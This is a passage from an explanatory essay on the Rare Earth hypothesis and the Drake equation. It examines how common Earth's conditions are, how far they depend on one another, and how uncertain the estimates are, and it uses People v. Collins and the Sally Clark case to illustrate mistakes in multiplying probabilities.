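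Nobody knows how common large moons are, because telescopes cannot yet detect them around Earth-sized planets. In *Numerical Testing of The Rare Earth Hypothesis using Monte Carlo Realisation Techniques*, the astronomers Duncan Forgan and Ken Rice mention a rule of thumb that about a quarter of rocky planets have a substantial moon. That is also the proportion among the Solar System's four rocky planets, a very small sample. If the rule is right, requiring a large moon would lower N only fourfold.

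### A giant planet as a shield

The argument that Jupiter shields Earth came from studies of comets that fall in from the Oort cloud, a distant shell of icy bodies around the Solar System. Ramirez cites earlier work in which Jupiter reduced the number of impacts on Earth by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If the same reduction applied to all impacts, few planets without a Jupiter would stay safe for long.

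Jonathan Horner and Barrie Jones, then at the Open University, tested the idea with computer simulations. In *Jupiter – Friend or Foe? I* (2008), they describe three groups of objects that threaten Earth: asteroids, short-period comets from beyond Neptune, and long-period comets from the Oort cloud. For each group, they put a giant planet in Jupiter's orbit, varied its mass, and counted the objects that hit Earth.

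Jupiter did shield Earth from long-period comets. In the third paper of the series, Horner, Jones and Chambers (2009) found that these comets hit Earth most often when there was no giant planet, and less often as the giant planet's mass increased. But long-period comets account for only about 5 percent of the impacts on Earth.

The results for short-period comets were very different. The second paper, *Jupiter – Friend or Foe? II* (2009), followed the Centaurs, icy bodies among the giant planets that can become short-period comets. With the real Jupiter, 240 of them hit Earth, and with no Jupiter, 180 did. But Jupiter also reduces the number of such objects, so Horner and Jones raised the no-Jupiter figure by about 40 percent, to 260, which is only 8 percent more than the figure with Jupiter.

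The most dangerous planet was one with a fifth of Jupiter's mass, which was heavy enough to throw objects towards Earth but too light to clear them away quickly. Horner and Jones describe a similar pattern for asteroids in a 2012 summary, *Quantifying Jupiter's influence on the Earth's impact flux*, and conclude that Jupiter endangers Earth at least as much as it protects it.

About one star in ten has a giant planet like Jupiter or Saturn. If complex life needed such a planet as a shield against impacts, this condition would reduce N tenfold. But the shield hardly works, and if planets without a Jupiter suffer only slightly more impacts, they should produce complex life almost as often, making the multiplier close to 1. The Space Review's *Not-so-rare Earth?* objected instead that Jupiters are common, because 193 of the 270 planets then known outside the Solar System were gas giants. That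 argument is weak, since giants are the easiest planets to find.

The simulations cover only impacts, and only in a system otherwise like ours. Jupiter may have mattered in other ways, for example by affecting how much water reached the young Earth.

### Plate tectonics, continents and oceans

Plate tectonics regulates the climate, and it supplies the ocean and land with nutrients by recycling material between Earth's surface and its interior. Earth is the only planet in the Solar System with plate tectonics today. Ward and Brownlee thought it was rare because they suspected it needed a lucky event, the impact that formed the Moon.

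Spohn, Roberge and colleagues (2026), in *Exo-Geoscience Perspectives Beyond Habitability*, argue that life depends more on the recycling of material than on rigid plates. Before modern plate tectonics, Earth may have had a "squishy lid", a warmer, softer outer layer that deformed instead of breaking into plates. It probably recycled material and released heat at rates similar to those of plate tectonics. Mars and Venus may also have had moving surfaces early in their histories. If any of these arrangements is enough for life, plate tectonics is not required and more planets may qualify.

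Knowing when plate tectonics began would help show what depends on it, but geologists' estimates range from over four billion years ago to about 540 million years ago. Robert Stern and Taras Gerya, who favour a late start, argued in 2024 that the gradual change to modern plate tectonics, between about 1 billion and 540 million years ago, greatly sped up the evolution of complex species. They also argued that a technological species needs both oceans, where simple life can develop, and continents, where the species can build technology.

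Stern and Gerya added two fractions to the Drake equation: the share of habitable planets with substantial continents and oceans, and the share of those planets that have had plate tectonics for at least 500 million years. They estimated that the product is below 0.2 percent and may be below 0.003 percent. This would reduce the estimated number of civilisations by a factor of at least 500 and perhaps more than 30,000, far more than the other four conditions would, given the figures above.

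Their argument relies heavily on a coincidence of timing on one planet. If plate tectonics began late, it started at about the same time as animals appeared and might have caused their spread. If it began four billion years ago, it operated for most of Earth's history without producing animals, though it could still have been necessary for them. Their argument also includes the need for dry land, which applies only to technology. Sea animals do not need continents, so this condition belongs in an estimate of civilisations, not in Ward and Brownlee's count of planets with animals.

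Continents could matter to sea animals indirectly, through oxygen. *Water versus land on temperate rocky planets* (2025) argues that a planet covered entirely by water, or entirely by land, would have less photosynthesis and so produce less oxygen, which large, active organisms may need. But the oxygen level in the air also depends on how quickly rocks and volcanic gases remove it, and those rates are hard to predict for another planet.

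Nobody can yet observe plate tectonics on a planet around another star, and theorists disagree about whether planets larger than Earth are more or less likely to have it.

| Condition | How common is it? | Does complex life need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rocky planet in the habitable zone | Partly measured: 1 to 88 per 100 Sun-like stars | Good physical reasons for life on a planet's surface |
| Favourable place in the Galaxy | Modelled: perhaps 1 star in 10, but models conflict | Modelled: depends on the harm that supernovae do |
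| Large moon | Guessed: perhaps 1 rocky planet in 4 | Modelled: may matter most for life on land |
| Giant planet as a shield | Measured: about 1 star in 10 | Modelled: probably not |
| Plate tectonics | Guessed: 1 of 4 rocky planets in the Solar System today | Disputed: other kinds of recycling may be enough |

### A simulation of the Rare Earth criteria

To estimate how much difference such conditions make together, Forgan and Rice simulated 30 populations of stars, each with a billion stars, about a hundredth of the number in the Galaxy. They drew each star's mass, position, composition and planets at random from distributions based on observations and theory. In the simulation, life then developed in stages on suitable planets, with occasional disasters that set it back or wiped it out.

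They ran two versions. In the baseline version, microbes could arise wherever the surface temperature was between 0 and 100 °C, and animals wherever it was between 4 and 50 °C. In the Rare Earth version, animals also needed:

- a planet with 0.5 to 2 times Earth's mass
- a star with 0.5 to 1.5 times the Sun's mass
- at least one moon
- a planet of more than ten Earth masses in an outer orbit

These four conditions made animal life about 10,000 times rarer, as four independent factors of 0.1 would. Hundreds of planets in each population still produced intelligent life. Scaled up to the whole Galaxy, that would be tens of thousands of planets, although Forgan and Rice trust the comparison between the two versions more than the absolute numbers.

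The simulation shows how restrictive the four conditions are, but it assumes that animals need all of them and doesn't test this. Two of the conditions also poorly represent what Ward and Brownlee had in mind. Any body lighter than Pluto counts as a moon if it lies within a planet's gravitational reach. Pluto has less than a fifth of the Moon's mass, so such a moon would do little to steady a planet's tilt. The outer planet can be as light as ten Earth masses, while Jupiter's mass is 318 Earths. The rule therefore accepts a planet of about 64 Earth masses, the mass that sent the most Centaurs towards Earth in Horner and Jones's simulations. The model leaves out plate tectonics.

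### Unusual or essential?

Ward and Brownlee drew up their list by studying the one planet known to have animals. The astronomer David Darling objected in 2001 that this method cannot separate what animals need from what Earth merely happens to have. "There is going to be something idiosyncratic about every planet in space," he wrote, as quoted in The Space Review. A condition suggests that complex life is rare only if it is both unusual and essential, and Darling had seen no evidence that any of Earth's conditions was both.

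Almost anything will look unusual in some respect if we examine enough of its features. Suppose we compare planets on 20 unrelated traits and call a planet unusual on a trait if it falls in the top tenth. On average, a planet will be unusual on two traits, and only 12 percent of planets (0.9²⁰) will be unusual on none.

Ramirez reports that the Sun is also less active than nearly every comparable star measured, but Bryson and colleagues place it only in the quietest third on the timescale of a planet's transit. Either way, its calmness supports the argument for rarity only if animals could not evolve around a more active star.

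Most of the evidence on the five conditions supports Darling. A rocky planet in the habitable zone is the condition most likely to be essential, but such planets are not very rare. Most stars lack a Jupiter, but the shield it would provide seems unnecessary. Plate tectonics is the best candidate for a condition that is both rare and essential, but it is also the hardest to check.

The astronomer Caleb Scharf makes a related objection in Scientific American's *The Great Alien Debate*, with a story about a lottery winner. A cousin calls to share a new phone number, and some of its digits later appear on the side of a bus. A scrap of newspaper advertising the lottery sticks to the winner's shoe. A colleague keeps saying "prize" in a meeting. On the way home, the winner buys the ticket that wins the jackpot. In hindsight, the winner sees a chain of unlikely events that all had to happen, but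 someone was going to win, and any other winner could have told an equally improbable story.

Scharf accepts that some of the steps were necessary. The winner had to buy a ticket, for instance, but did not have to see the bus. The mistake is to assume that no other route could have led to the win. Earth's history likewise includes a giant impact, a particular arrangement of planets and a sequence of climates, and we cannot tell from one case which of these were necessary for animals.

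The comparison is limited because a lottery has published rules and usually produces a winner, whereas we do not know how many planets "win" or whether the Galaxy was bound to contain one. Scharf likewise concludes that we have no idea how many other winning tickets there are. His objection therefore undermines an argument that complex life is rare, but does not show that it is common.

### How a second route changes the probability

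If an outcome can happen in two ways, A and B, its probability is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

We subtract the last term because adding the first two counts the cases where both happen twice.

Suppose that animals need a stable climate, that 1 percent of planets have one because of a large moon, and that 5 percent have one because they rotate slowly. If the two causes are independent, the probability of a stable climate is 0.01 + 0.05 − 0.0005, or about 6 percent. Someone who considered only the moon would use 1 percent for this factor, about a sixth of the correct value.

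The effect grows when several conditions have substitutes. The Rare Earth equation gives 0.5 planets with animals among 500 billion stars if its nine remaining fractions multiply to one in a trillion. If those fractions are equal, each is about 0.046. Suppose each condition has one substitute that is independent of it and just as common. Each fraction then rises to 0.046 + 0.046 − 0.046², or about 0.091. The product becomes roughly 410 times larger, and the expected number of planets rises from 0.5 to about 200, even though each original condition is as rare as before.

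A list of the conditions Earth met therefore gives, at best, the probability of complex life arising by Earth's route. The total probability cannot be lower than that, but it could be much higher, depending on whether other routes exist and how likely they are. A substitute a thousand times rarer than the original condition would barely raise the total, and some conditions may have no substitute.

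### Conditions based on physics

Defenders of the Rare Earth hypothesis can reply that some conditions come from physics and chemistry and would be on the list even if nobody had studied Earth's history. For example, a planet must have enough gravity to hold an atmosphere. They can also point out that the alternatives are mostly hypothetical. *Setting the Stage for Habitable Planets*, a review of habitable zones, calls the possibility of a habitable environment away from the surface of a rocky planet "highly speculative".

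Helmut Lammer, Manuel Scherf and Laurenz Sproß have developed this approach furthest. Their 2024 paper, *Eta Earth Revisited I*, defines an "Earth-like habitat" as a rocky planet in the habitable zone for complex life, with an atmosphere made mainly of nitrogen and oxygen and only a little carbon dioxide. They base the definition on the limits above which gases harm animals. Ramirez uses similar limits, about 0.1 bar of carbon dioxide and 2 bar of nitrogen for many land animals (total air pressure at sea level is about 1 bar). Above these limits, the gases can have a narcotic effect that may be fatal.

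A star's intense radiation can also strip a planet of such an atmosphere by heating the upper air until it escapes into space. Scherf, Lammer and Sproß (2023), in *The host star as a crucial factor*, conclude that the smallest stars pose several problems for planets with Earth-like air, while stars of about 0.8 solar masses look promising. The problems with small stars matter more than a modest change in eta-Earth, because most stars in the Galaxy are small.

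In *Eta Earth Revisited II* (2024), the same researchers estimate the maximum number of Earth-like habitats in the Galaxy. They include only requirements that scientists can already quantify, and combine models of where and when stars formed, which parts of the Galaxy are suitable and which atmospheres would be stable. *Constraining the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilization in the Galaxy* (2026) reports their central figure as 250,000, with a range from about 10,000 to 7.4 million. The 2026 paper uses this figure as the number of habitable Earth-like planets and assumes that life arises on all of them. It therefore treats an upper limit as an estimate, although the requirements left out would lower the number.

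The figure is a maximum only for animals that breathe roughly the same air as those on Earth. Lammer and colleagues state this assumption, and Ramirez concedes that life elsewhere might have different limits. Some conditions therefore depend more than others on what life on Earth is like. Physics determines whether a planet loses its atmosphere, regardless of what lives there, but how toxic carbon dioxide is to an animal depends on how its body works, and whether it needs oxygen depends on how it gets its energy.

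Even for animals like ours, the maximum does not by itself make Earth nearly unique. If the Galaxy has 250,000 Earth-like habitats and complex life appears on one in 5,000 of them, 50 planets have animals. The expected number falls to 0.5 only if complex life appears on one in 500,000. Plate tectonics might account for much of that reduction if Stern and Gerya are right and animals need it as much as civilisations do. The rest would have to come from conditions that nobody has measured, or from biology.

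## What if the conditions are not independent?

Even if we knew exactly how common each condition is, we would still need to know how often they occur together to work out how many planets meet all of them. If plate tectonics is more common on planets with a large moon than on other planets, multiplying the two separate fractions underestimates how many planets have both.

### What the separate probabilities leave open

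Suppose that complex life needs ten conditions and each holds on 10 percent of planets. If the same planets meet every condition, the probability that all ten hold is 10 percent. It cannot be higher, because only 10 percent of planets meet any given condition. At the other extreme, the planets might fall into ten equal groups, each meeting a different condition. No planet would then meet more than one condition, so the probability that all ten hold would be zero.

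If 10% of planets meet each of ten conditions and the conditions are independent, the chance that a planet meets all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. A galaxy with 100 billion planets would then have about ten that qualify. Without independence, the number could be zero if some conditions rule out others, or ten billion if the same planets meet all ten.

For n conditions with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the probability that all of them hold has these limits:

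- It is at most the smallest of the n probabilities.
- It is at least p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1), or zero if that sum is negative.

If ten conditions each hold on 95 percent of planets, each rules out 5 percent. Together they rule out at most 50 percent, so between 50 and 95 percent of planets meet all ten. If the conditions are independent, the share is about 60 percent. Dependence therefore makes little difference when every condition is common, but when ten conditions each hold on only one planet in ten, it can make the share that meets all ten a billion times larger than if they were independent.

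Checking the conditions two at a time narrows the range of possible values for the probability that all of them hold, but doesn't determine it. For example, suppose two coins are tossed and the three conditions are that the first lands heads, the second lands heads, and the two match. Each condition has a probability of 1/2, and any two are independent. But the probability that all three hold is 1/4, rather than the 1/8 that multiplying would give, because the coins always match when both land heads. If the third condition is instead that the coins differ, any two conditions are still independent, but all three can never hold together.

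### A common cause

Conditions often occur together because they share a cause. Suppose that a tenth of planetary systems are favourable, perhaps because they formed from gas with a useful mix of elements. In these systems each of the ten conditions holds with probability 0.7, and everywhere else with probability 1/30. Each condition still holds on 10 percent of planets overall:

0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1/30 = 0.07 + 0.03 = 0.1

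Suppose also that the conditions are independent within each kind of system. We can then multiply within each kind and take the weighted average:

0.1 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.9 × (1/30)¹⁰ ≈ 0.0028

About 0.28 percent of planets meet all ten conditions, roughly 28 million times the share expected if the conditions were independent. A galaxy with 100 billion planets has about 280 million such planets instead of ten, nearly all of them in favourable systems.

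The chain rule shows where the difference comes from. A planet chosen at random has a 10 percent chance of meeting the first condition. Of the planets that meet it, 70 percent are in favourable systems, so the chance of meeting the second condition is 50 percent. Of the planets that meet both, 98 percent are in favourable systems, so the chance of meeting the third is 69 percent. Each later condition has a chance close to 70 percent. Someone who uses 10 percent for every factor ignores that a planet that has met the earlier conditions is more likely to be in a favourable system.

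Even a weak common cause can greatly raise the probability of meeting all the conditions. Suppose each condition holds with probability 0.3 in the favourable tenth and about 0.078 elsewhere, which again gives 10 percent overall. Meeting one condition then raises the chance of meeting another from 10 percent to only 14 percent, a difference a small survey could easily miss. But the probability of meeting all ten is about 6 in 10 million, almost 6,000 times what it would be if the conditions were independent.

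### Conditions that work against each other

Dependence between conditions can also make the product of their probabilities too high. Stars near the centre of the Galaxy tend to have more heavy elements, which rocky planets need, but supernovae are also more frequent there. Suppose the inner half of a galaxy's stars have enough heavy elements and the outer 60 percent are safe from supernovae. Multiplying gives 30 percent, but only the 10 percent of stars in the overlap meet both conditions. If only the outer half were safe, no star would meet both. The boundaries in a real galaxy are gradual, so the conflict is less severe.

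Several conflicts of this kind can make it unlikely that any planet meets every condition, even among a large number of planets. Suppose ten conditions, each with a probability of 0.1, form five opposing pairs. Meeting one condition in a pair reduces the chance of meeting the other from 0.1 to 0.01, and the pairs are independent of one another. The probability of meeting all ten falls from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹⁵. With 100 billion planets, the expected number that meet all ten falls from 10 to 0.0001.

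Critics who use dependence between the conditions to argue that complex life is more common than the Rare Earth hypothesis implies therefore also have to show that the links mostly make the conditions more likely to occur together.

### Physical links between the conditions

Some conditions on Ward and Brownlee's list are probably not independent. Stars with few heavy elements have fewer giant planets and fewer planets slightly larger than Earth. *Fermi's Paradox* includes uranium and thorium among the Rare Earth conditions, because a planet's interior may need enough of them for plate tectonics. A system that formed from gas rich in heavy elements may therefore be more likely to have a rocky planet, a giant planet like Jupiter and plate tectonics, although a system rich in iron is not necessarily rich in uranium and thorium.

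The giant impact that formed the Moon may also have started plate tectonics and brought much of Earth's water, so these three conditions may not be independent. Suppose that one rocky planet in a hundred has such an impact, that the impact always produces a large moon and plate tectonics, and that no other rocky planet has either. Each feature then occurs on one planet in a hundred. Multiplying the two fractions gives one planet in 10,000 with both, but the correct answer is one in a hundred, because multiplying counts the rarity of the impact twice.

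A permanent day side and the loss of an Earth-like atmosphere are both problems for planets of small stars, so they rule out many of the same planets. If 60 percent of stars are small and their planets always have both problems, while planets of other stars have neither, 40 percent of stars remain. Treating the two problems as independent would mean multiplying 0.4 by 0.4, which leaves only 16 percent.

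Nobody has measured how all these links combine. A simulation such as Forgan and Rice's can account for the links it models, because it counts the simulated planets that meet every condition instead of multiplying separate fractions. But it misses any links the modellers left out, such as those involving plate tectonics.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, who wrote *Fermi's Paradox*, makes the broader objection that Rare Earth theorists imagine changing one feature of the Solar System while everything else stays the same. Earth formed in a system that included Jupiter, so without Jupiter it might not have formed, or might have been so different that we would hesitate to call it Earth. He therefore calls the question of what would happen to Earth without Jupiter "self-contradictory".

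That goes too far, because a simulation can remove Jupiter to isolate one of its effects. Horner and Jones's simulations of impacts did this, and Ćirković himself cites them against the Rare Earth hypothesis. But a simulation of Earth without Jupiter does not show what planets are like in systems that never had a Jupiter. Those systems may also differ in water, comet supply, and the number and orbits of their rocky planets. Multiplying by the fraction of systems with a Jupiter is therefore correct only if the other fractions apply to systems that have one. We cannot determine from Ćirković's objection whether using the correct fractions would raise or lower the result.

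### Links between planets

Outcomes on different planets can also be linked. Ćirković describes a proposal by the astrophysicist James Annis that gamma-ray bursts, which are extremely powerful explosions, have repeatedly set back life across much of the Galaxy. A single burst could prevent civilisations from arising on many planets at once. If each planet's chance of success stays the same, such a link doesn't change the expected number of successes, N, but it makes a galaxy with no successes more likely than e⁻ᴺ, the probability for independent planets.

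Ćirković uses this point to compare explanations of the Fermi paradox, and prefers those that rely on a few shared causes to those that need the same thing to happen separately in many places. Suppose that 10,000 civilisations have arisen and that each independently has a 99.9 percent chance of destroying itself. About ten should survive, and the chance that none does is about 0.005 percent. Self-destruction would therefore have to be almost universal to explain the silence, whereas one large catastrophe could affect many civilisations at once.

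### Dependence through shared ignorance

Dependence can also come from what we don't know. Suppose a jar is full of beans that are all one colour, and that red, green and blue are equally likely. The chance that the first bean we take out is blue is 1/3. The chance that the first hundred are all blue is also 1/3, because once we see the first bean, we know the colour of the rest. If we treated the draws as independent, we would get (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

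No bean affects the colour of any other, so the draws would be independent for someone who had already looked into the jar and knew the mix of colours. Physical dependence remains even with that kind of knowledge. If giant impacts produce both large moons and plate tectonics, the two will still occur together after we have learned exactly how common each one is.

The distinction matters when we go from one planet to a whole galaxy. In the common-cause example, a tenth of systems are favourable, and the galaxy has about 280 million successes. Suppose instead that all systems are alike, with a 10 percent chance that they are all favourable. A single planet still has a 0.28 percent chance of success, and the expected number of successes is still 280 million. But the galaxy now has a 10 percent chance of about 2.8 billion successes, and otherwise it almost certainly has none.

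Estimates for the biological steps to complex life probably share some uncertainty of this kind. If evolution tends to produce more complex organisms wherever it has enough time, several of those steps may be easier than they seem. Evidence that one step is easy would then be reason to raise the estimated probabilities of the others.

### What would the discovery of alien life tell us?

The economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops nearly all planets from producing a civilisation we could see from far away. Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that finding life elsewhere would be bad news for humanity, because it would suggest that the early steps are not very difficult, making the main barrier more likely to lie ahead of us.

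Verendel and Häggström (2015), in *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity*, tested this argument mathematically and found that it depends on whether our estimates of the barriers are correlated. They wrote the expected number of civilisations visible across the observable universe as

N = (number of suitable planets) × r × s × q

Here r is the probability that a suitable planet develops simple life, at about the level of amoebas, s is the probability that such life leads to a civilisation like ours, and q is the probability that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. There may be around 10²² suitable planets, but we see no other civilisations, so the product of r, s and q is probably very small.

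Verendel and Häggström used Bayesian statistics, which starts with a "prior", a description of how plausible each possible value is before the evidence comes in. They then calculated how the expected value of q would change if, in addition to the silence, we found life on one other planet. They tried three priors:

| Prior | Link between r, s and q | Effect of finding life on expected q |
|---|---|---|
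| Every value from 0 to 1 equally likely | None | Falls |
| Every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 equally likely | None | Falls |
| Every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1 equally likely | All three always equal | Rises |

The second prior was introduced because the first almost rules out very small values. The first gives only a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance that r is below 10⁻⁵⁰, even though the origin of life might have required an extremely unlikely molecule to form. With both independent priors, finding a civilisation like ours would lower the expected q even more than finding simple life would.

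A simplified version with two steps shows why the results differ. Suppose that the origin of life and the later growth of a civilisation are each either easy or hard, and that the four combinations are equally likely. The silence rules out the case in which both are easy. The later step is easy in one of the three remaining cases. If we then find alien microbes, the origin of life is probably easy, so the later step is probably hard.

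Now suppose that the two steps are equally difficult, so that they are both easy, both moderate or both hard. The silence rules out "easy", and the discovery of microbes makes "hard" unlikely. That leaves "moderate", so the later step looks less difficult than it did before the discovery.

The third prior reflects the idea that a universe may be either generally good at producing complexity or generally sterile. Verendel and Häggström call it "a bit too extreme", since it excludes every case where the three probabilities differ. In an appendix, they prove that the result still holds after mixing in a small amount of the first prior, which allows all combinations. But the mixture still gives nearly all its weight to equal values, so it does not show how a moderate correlation would affect the result.

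The good news under the third prior would also be modest. Given the silence, r, s and q are unlikely to be much above the cube root of 10⁻²², or about one in 20 million. With 10²² planets, finding simple life would raise the expected value of q about 120-fold, but only to about one in 50 million.

The dependence in this model comes entirely from our not knowing r, s and q. Once their values are fixed, planets succeed or fail independently, and we can multiply the three numbers by the chain rule. The three numbers are correlated only in the prior, just as the colours of the beans are correlated only for someone who has not looked into the jar.

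### People v. Collins

In June 1964, someone pushed Juanita Brooks to the ground in a Los Angeles alley and stole her purse. She saw a young woman with blond hair running away. A neighbour saw a woman with a blond ponytail get into a yellow car driven by a Black man with a beard and a moustache. The police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins, a married couple who broadly fitted the description.

At their trial, the prosecutor called a mathematics instructor to explain how to multiply the probabilities of independent events. The instructor could not say how common the couple's characteristics were, so the prosecutor supplied the numbers himself:

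| Characteristic | Prosecutor's probability |
|---|---|
| Partly yellow car | 1/10 |
| Man with a moustache | 1/4 |
| Woman with a ponytail | 1/10 |
| Woman with blond hair | 1/3 |
| Black man with a beard | 1/10 |
| Interracial couple in a car | 1/1,000 |

The product is one in 12 million. The prosecutor told the jury that his figures were conservative and that the true chance was more like one in a billion. The jury convicted both defendants, and Malcolm Collins appealed. The Supreme Court of California overturned his conviction by six votes to one in *People v. Collins* (1968).

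One of their reasons was that nobody had shown the six characteristics to be independent. For instance, men with beards often have moustaches. If all of them did, the moustache would add no information, and the product would rise to one in 3 million.

Fairley and Mosteller (1974) examined the problem in *A Conversation About Collins*, an imaginary dialogue between a lawyer and a statistician. The lawyer points out that a couple with a blond woman and a Black man is almost certain to be interracial, so the factor of 1/1,000 seems to count the same fact again. Leaving out that factor and the one for the moustache gives a probability of one in 3,000. But this is too high, because interracial couples were rare in 1964, so a couple with a blond woman was less likely than other couples to include a Black man.

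The statistician in the dialogue reads the prosecutor's table more generously, from the bottom up. Perhaps one couple in 1,000 was interracial, one in ten of those couples included a Black man with a beard, one in three of those included a woman with blond hair, and so on. The factors would then be conditional probabilities, and the prosecutor could multiply them using the chain rule. The 1/10 for a Black man with a beard fits this reading better, since the figure for the whole population would be nearer 1/50. The 1/4 for a moustache doesn't fit, because far more than a quarter of bearded men probably had one.

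Fairley and Mosteller suggest that the prosecution could have collected data by watching a thousand cars near the scene at the same time of day and counting how often two or three of the characteristics occurred together. This might have given a range for the probability, such as one in 10,000 to one in 100,000.

The prosecutor's argument would have had other faults even if the characteristics had been independent. He had no evidence for any of his six numbers. He also assumed that the witnesses had described the robbers correctly, although the man might, for example, have worn a false beard. Most importantly, one in 12 million was at best the chance that a random couple would fit the description, not the chance that the Collinses were innocent.

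The Supreme Court of California explained the last point in a mathematical appendix. It assumed that the prosecutor's figure of one in 12 million was right and calculated the chance that at least two couples in the area fitted the description, given that at least one did. For 12 million couples, the expected number of matches is 1, and the court put the chance of a second match at about 41 percent. The figure was therefore far from proof that the Collinses were the robbers. Kipping makes the same calculation for civilisations, with planets instead of couples.

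But the 41 percent depends on the number of couples, which the court said nobody could determine. Fairley and Mosteller show that if only 250,000 couples could have been at the scene, the chance that a second couple matches is about 1 percent. If the number of couples is the same but the description fits one couple in 25,000, the odds are about 2,200 to 1 that at least one other couple matches.

### Sally Clark

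In 1999, an English jury convicted the solicitor Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, who had died about a year apart. The prosecution's expert witness, the paediatrician Roy Meadow, told the jury that the chance of both dying of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS) was about one in 73 million. SIDS is the sudden death of a baby that remains unexplained after a thorough investigation. Meadow got his figure by squaring one in 8,543, which a large study had given as the risk of SIDS for families like Clark's.

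Clark's first appeal failed in 2000. In 2003, the Court of Appeal overturned her convictions, mainly because of laboratory results that nobody had disclosed at the trial.

The Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002) called the calculation invalid because nobody had shown that SIDS deaths in the same family were independent. Unknown genetic or environmental factors might put both children at risk, which would make a second death more likely after a first.

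Campbell, Hall and colleagues (2008) show in *Recurrence rates for sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS)* how known risk factors create such a link. They considered smoking in the home, no earned income, and a mother under 27 who already had a child.

| Number of these risk factors | Risk of SIDS |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 8,543 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,616 |
| 2 | 1 in 596 |
| 3 | 1 in 214 |
| All families | 1 in 1,300 |

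A family that has lost one baby is more likely than average to have several of these risk factors, and usually still has them when the next baby arrives. Campbell and colleagues modelled a population in which the two deaths were independent among families with the same number of risk factors. In the model, a family with one SIDS death had a one in 679 risk of another, about twice the average risk. Multiplying was correct within each group but not for the whole population, as in the example of the favourable planetary systems.

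Campbell and colleagues also compared the model with a British support programme for families who had already lost a baby. Among 6,373 families, 18 had a second SIDS death. The model predicted 14, with a plausible range of 7 to 21, if risk factors were especially common in these families. With risk factors at the levels found in the original study, it predicted only 5. They think there are probably other risk factors that nobody has identified.

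Only those unidentified factors matter for Meadow's calculation, because his figure of one in 8,543 was already the risk for families with none of the three known risk factors. Squaring it would have been correct if no other factor affected both children's risk.

Later studies suggest that SIDS deaths in the same family are often not independent. *Risk of Sudden Infant Death Syndrome Among Siblings of Children Who Died* (Glinge, Rossetti and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 2.6 million births in Denmark. Siblings of babies who had died of SIDS had about four times the usual risk, or 3.5 times after adjustment for the mother's age and education. Only eight siblings died, so the increase could plausibly be anywhere from twofold to eightfold. The study had little information on smoking or sleeping conditions and could not separate their effects from those of genes.

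In *Recurrent sudden unexpected death in infancy* (2020), Garstang, Campbell and colleagues found a larger increase in Britain. Among 6,608 babies born after a sudden unexpected death in the family, the rate of another such death was 3.93 per thousand, more than ten times the national rate of unexplained infant deaths. But that count included accidents, illnesses and homicides. The rate for unexplained deaths alone was 2.27 per thousand, about five to seven times the national rate, depending on the year used for comparison.

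In *Sudden Infant Death or Murder?* (2007), the philosopher Neven Sesardic defends Meadow's calculation against the statisticians. He argues that independence was a medical question and quotes several SIDS specialists who believed that a first death did not raise the risk of a second. Parents might also take extra care with their next baby, which would make a second death less likely. Even if the risk were four times higher after a first death, the chance of two deaths would still be only one in 18 million.

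The Danish and British results count against independence. But Sesardic is right that, arithmetically, wrongly assuming independence changes the result far less with two factors than with the ten in the planetary examples.

The Clark case also involved mistakes unrelated to dependence. Meadow told the jury that two such deaths would happen by chance about once in a hundred years. He had compared one in 73 million with Britain's roughly 700,000 births a year, but the one-in-73-million figure applied only to families without the three risk factors. The Royal Statistical Society also objected that the characteristics used to classify Clark's family came from the same data as the estimate of risk, which can bias the result.

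The most serious mistake, which some newspapers made, was to treat one in 73 million as the chance that Clark was innocent. Two SIDS deaths in one family are very unlikely, but so are two murders. Given that both babies died, the chance that she was innocent depends on how probable each explanation is compared with the other.

Dependence can change the probability of two murders as well as that of two SIDS deaths. Sesardic estimates that a single SIDS death is about 5.6 times as likely as a single murder, assuming that a tenth of recorded SIDS deaths are hidden murders. Squaring both probabilities would make two SIDS deaths about 31 times as likely as two murders. Sesardic rejects this calculation because a parent who had killed one baby without being caught would still be looking after the next, and that baby would be in much greater danger than an average child.

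Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a second murder after an undetected first one is one in a hundred, and that a first SIDS death makes a second four times as likely. Two SIDS deaths would then be only about one and a half times as likely as two murders, before considering any medical evidence. Nobody knows the true risk of a second murder, so the jury could not tell from the statistics which explanation was more likely.

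## What if the probabilities themselves are uncertain?

Most of the examples so far have used point estimates, a single best guess for each probability. For some factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, nobody knows enough to justify a single number, so the estimate should be a range, which may cover many orders of magnitude. Using ranges can greatly change the calculated chance that a galaxy is empty, even when each range is centred on the original guess.

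Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, researchers at the University of Oxford, applied this idea to the Drake equation in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They argue that the lack of any sign of alien civilizations seems paradoxical only because people treat rough guesses as exact.

### Nine uncertain factors

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" describes an invented galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which a civilisation arises only where nine conditions hold. Nobody knows the nine probabilities, but each is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

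The usual method replaces each range with its midpoint, 0.1. The product is then one in a billion, so N, the expected number of civilisations, is 100. The chance that the galaxy has none is then e⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

The alternative is a Monte Carlo simulation, which keeps the ranges. A computer draws a random value for each of the nine factors, multiplies them, and uses the product to calculate the chance that the galaxy is empty. It repeats this many times and averages the results, which gives a chance of about 21 percent.

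The two answers differ by more than 42 orders of magnitude because the chance of an empty galaxy, e⁻ᴺ, levels off near zero as N grows. It is practically zero whether N is 100 or 1,000, but 90 percent when N is 0.1, so runs with a very large N cannot offset runs with a very small one. Scott Alexander's *SSC Journal Club* (2018), on the blog Slate Star Codex, gives a simpler example, in which God flips a coin and makes 10 billion alien civilisations if it lands heads and none if it lands tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none.

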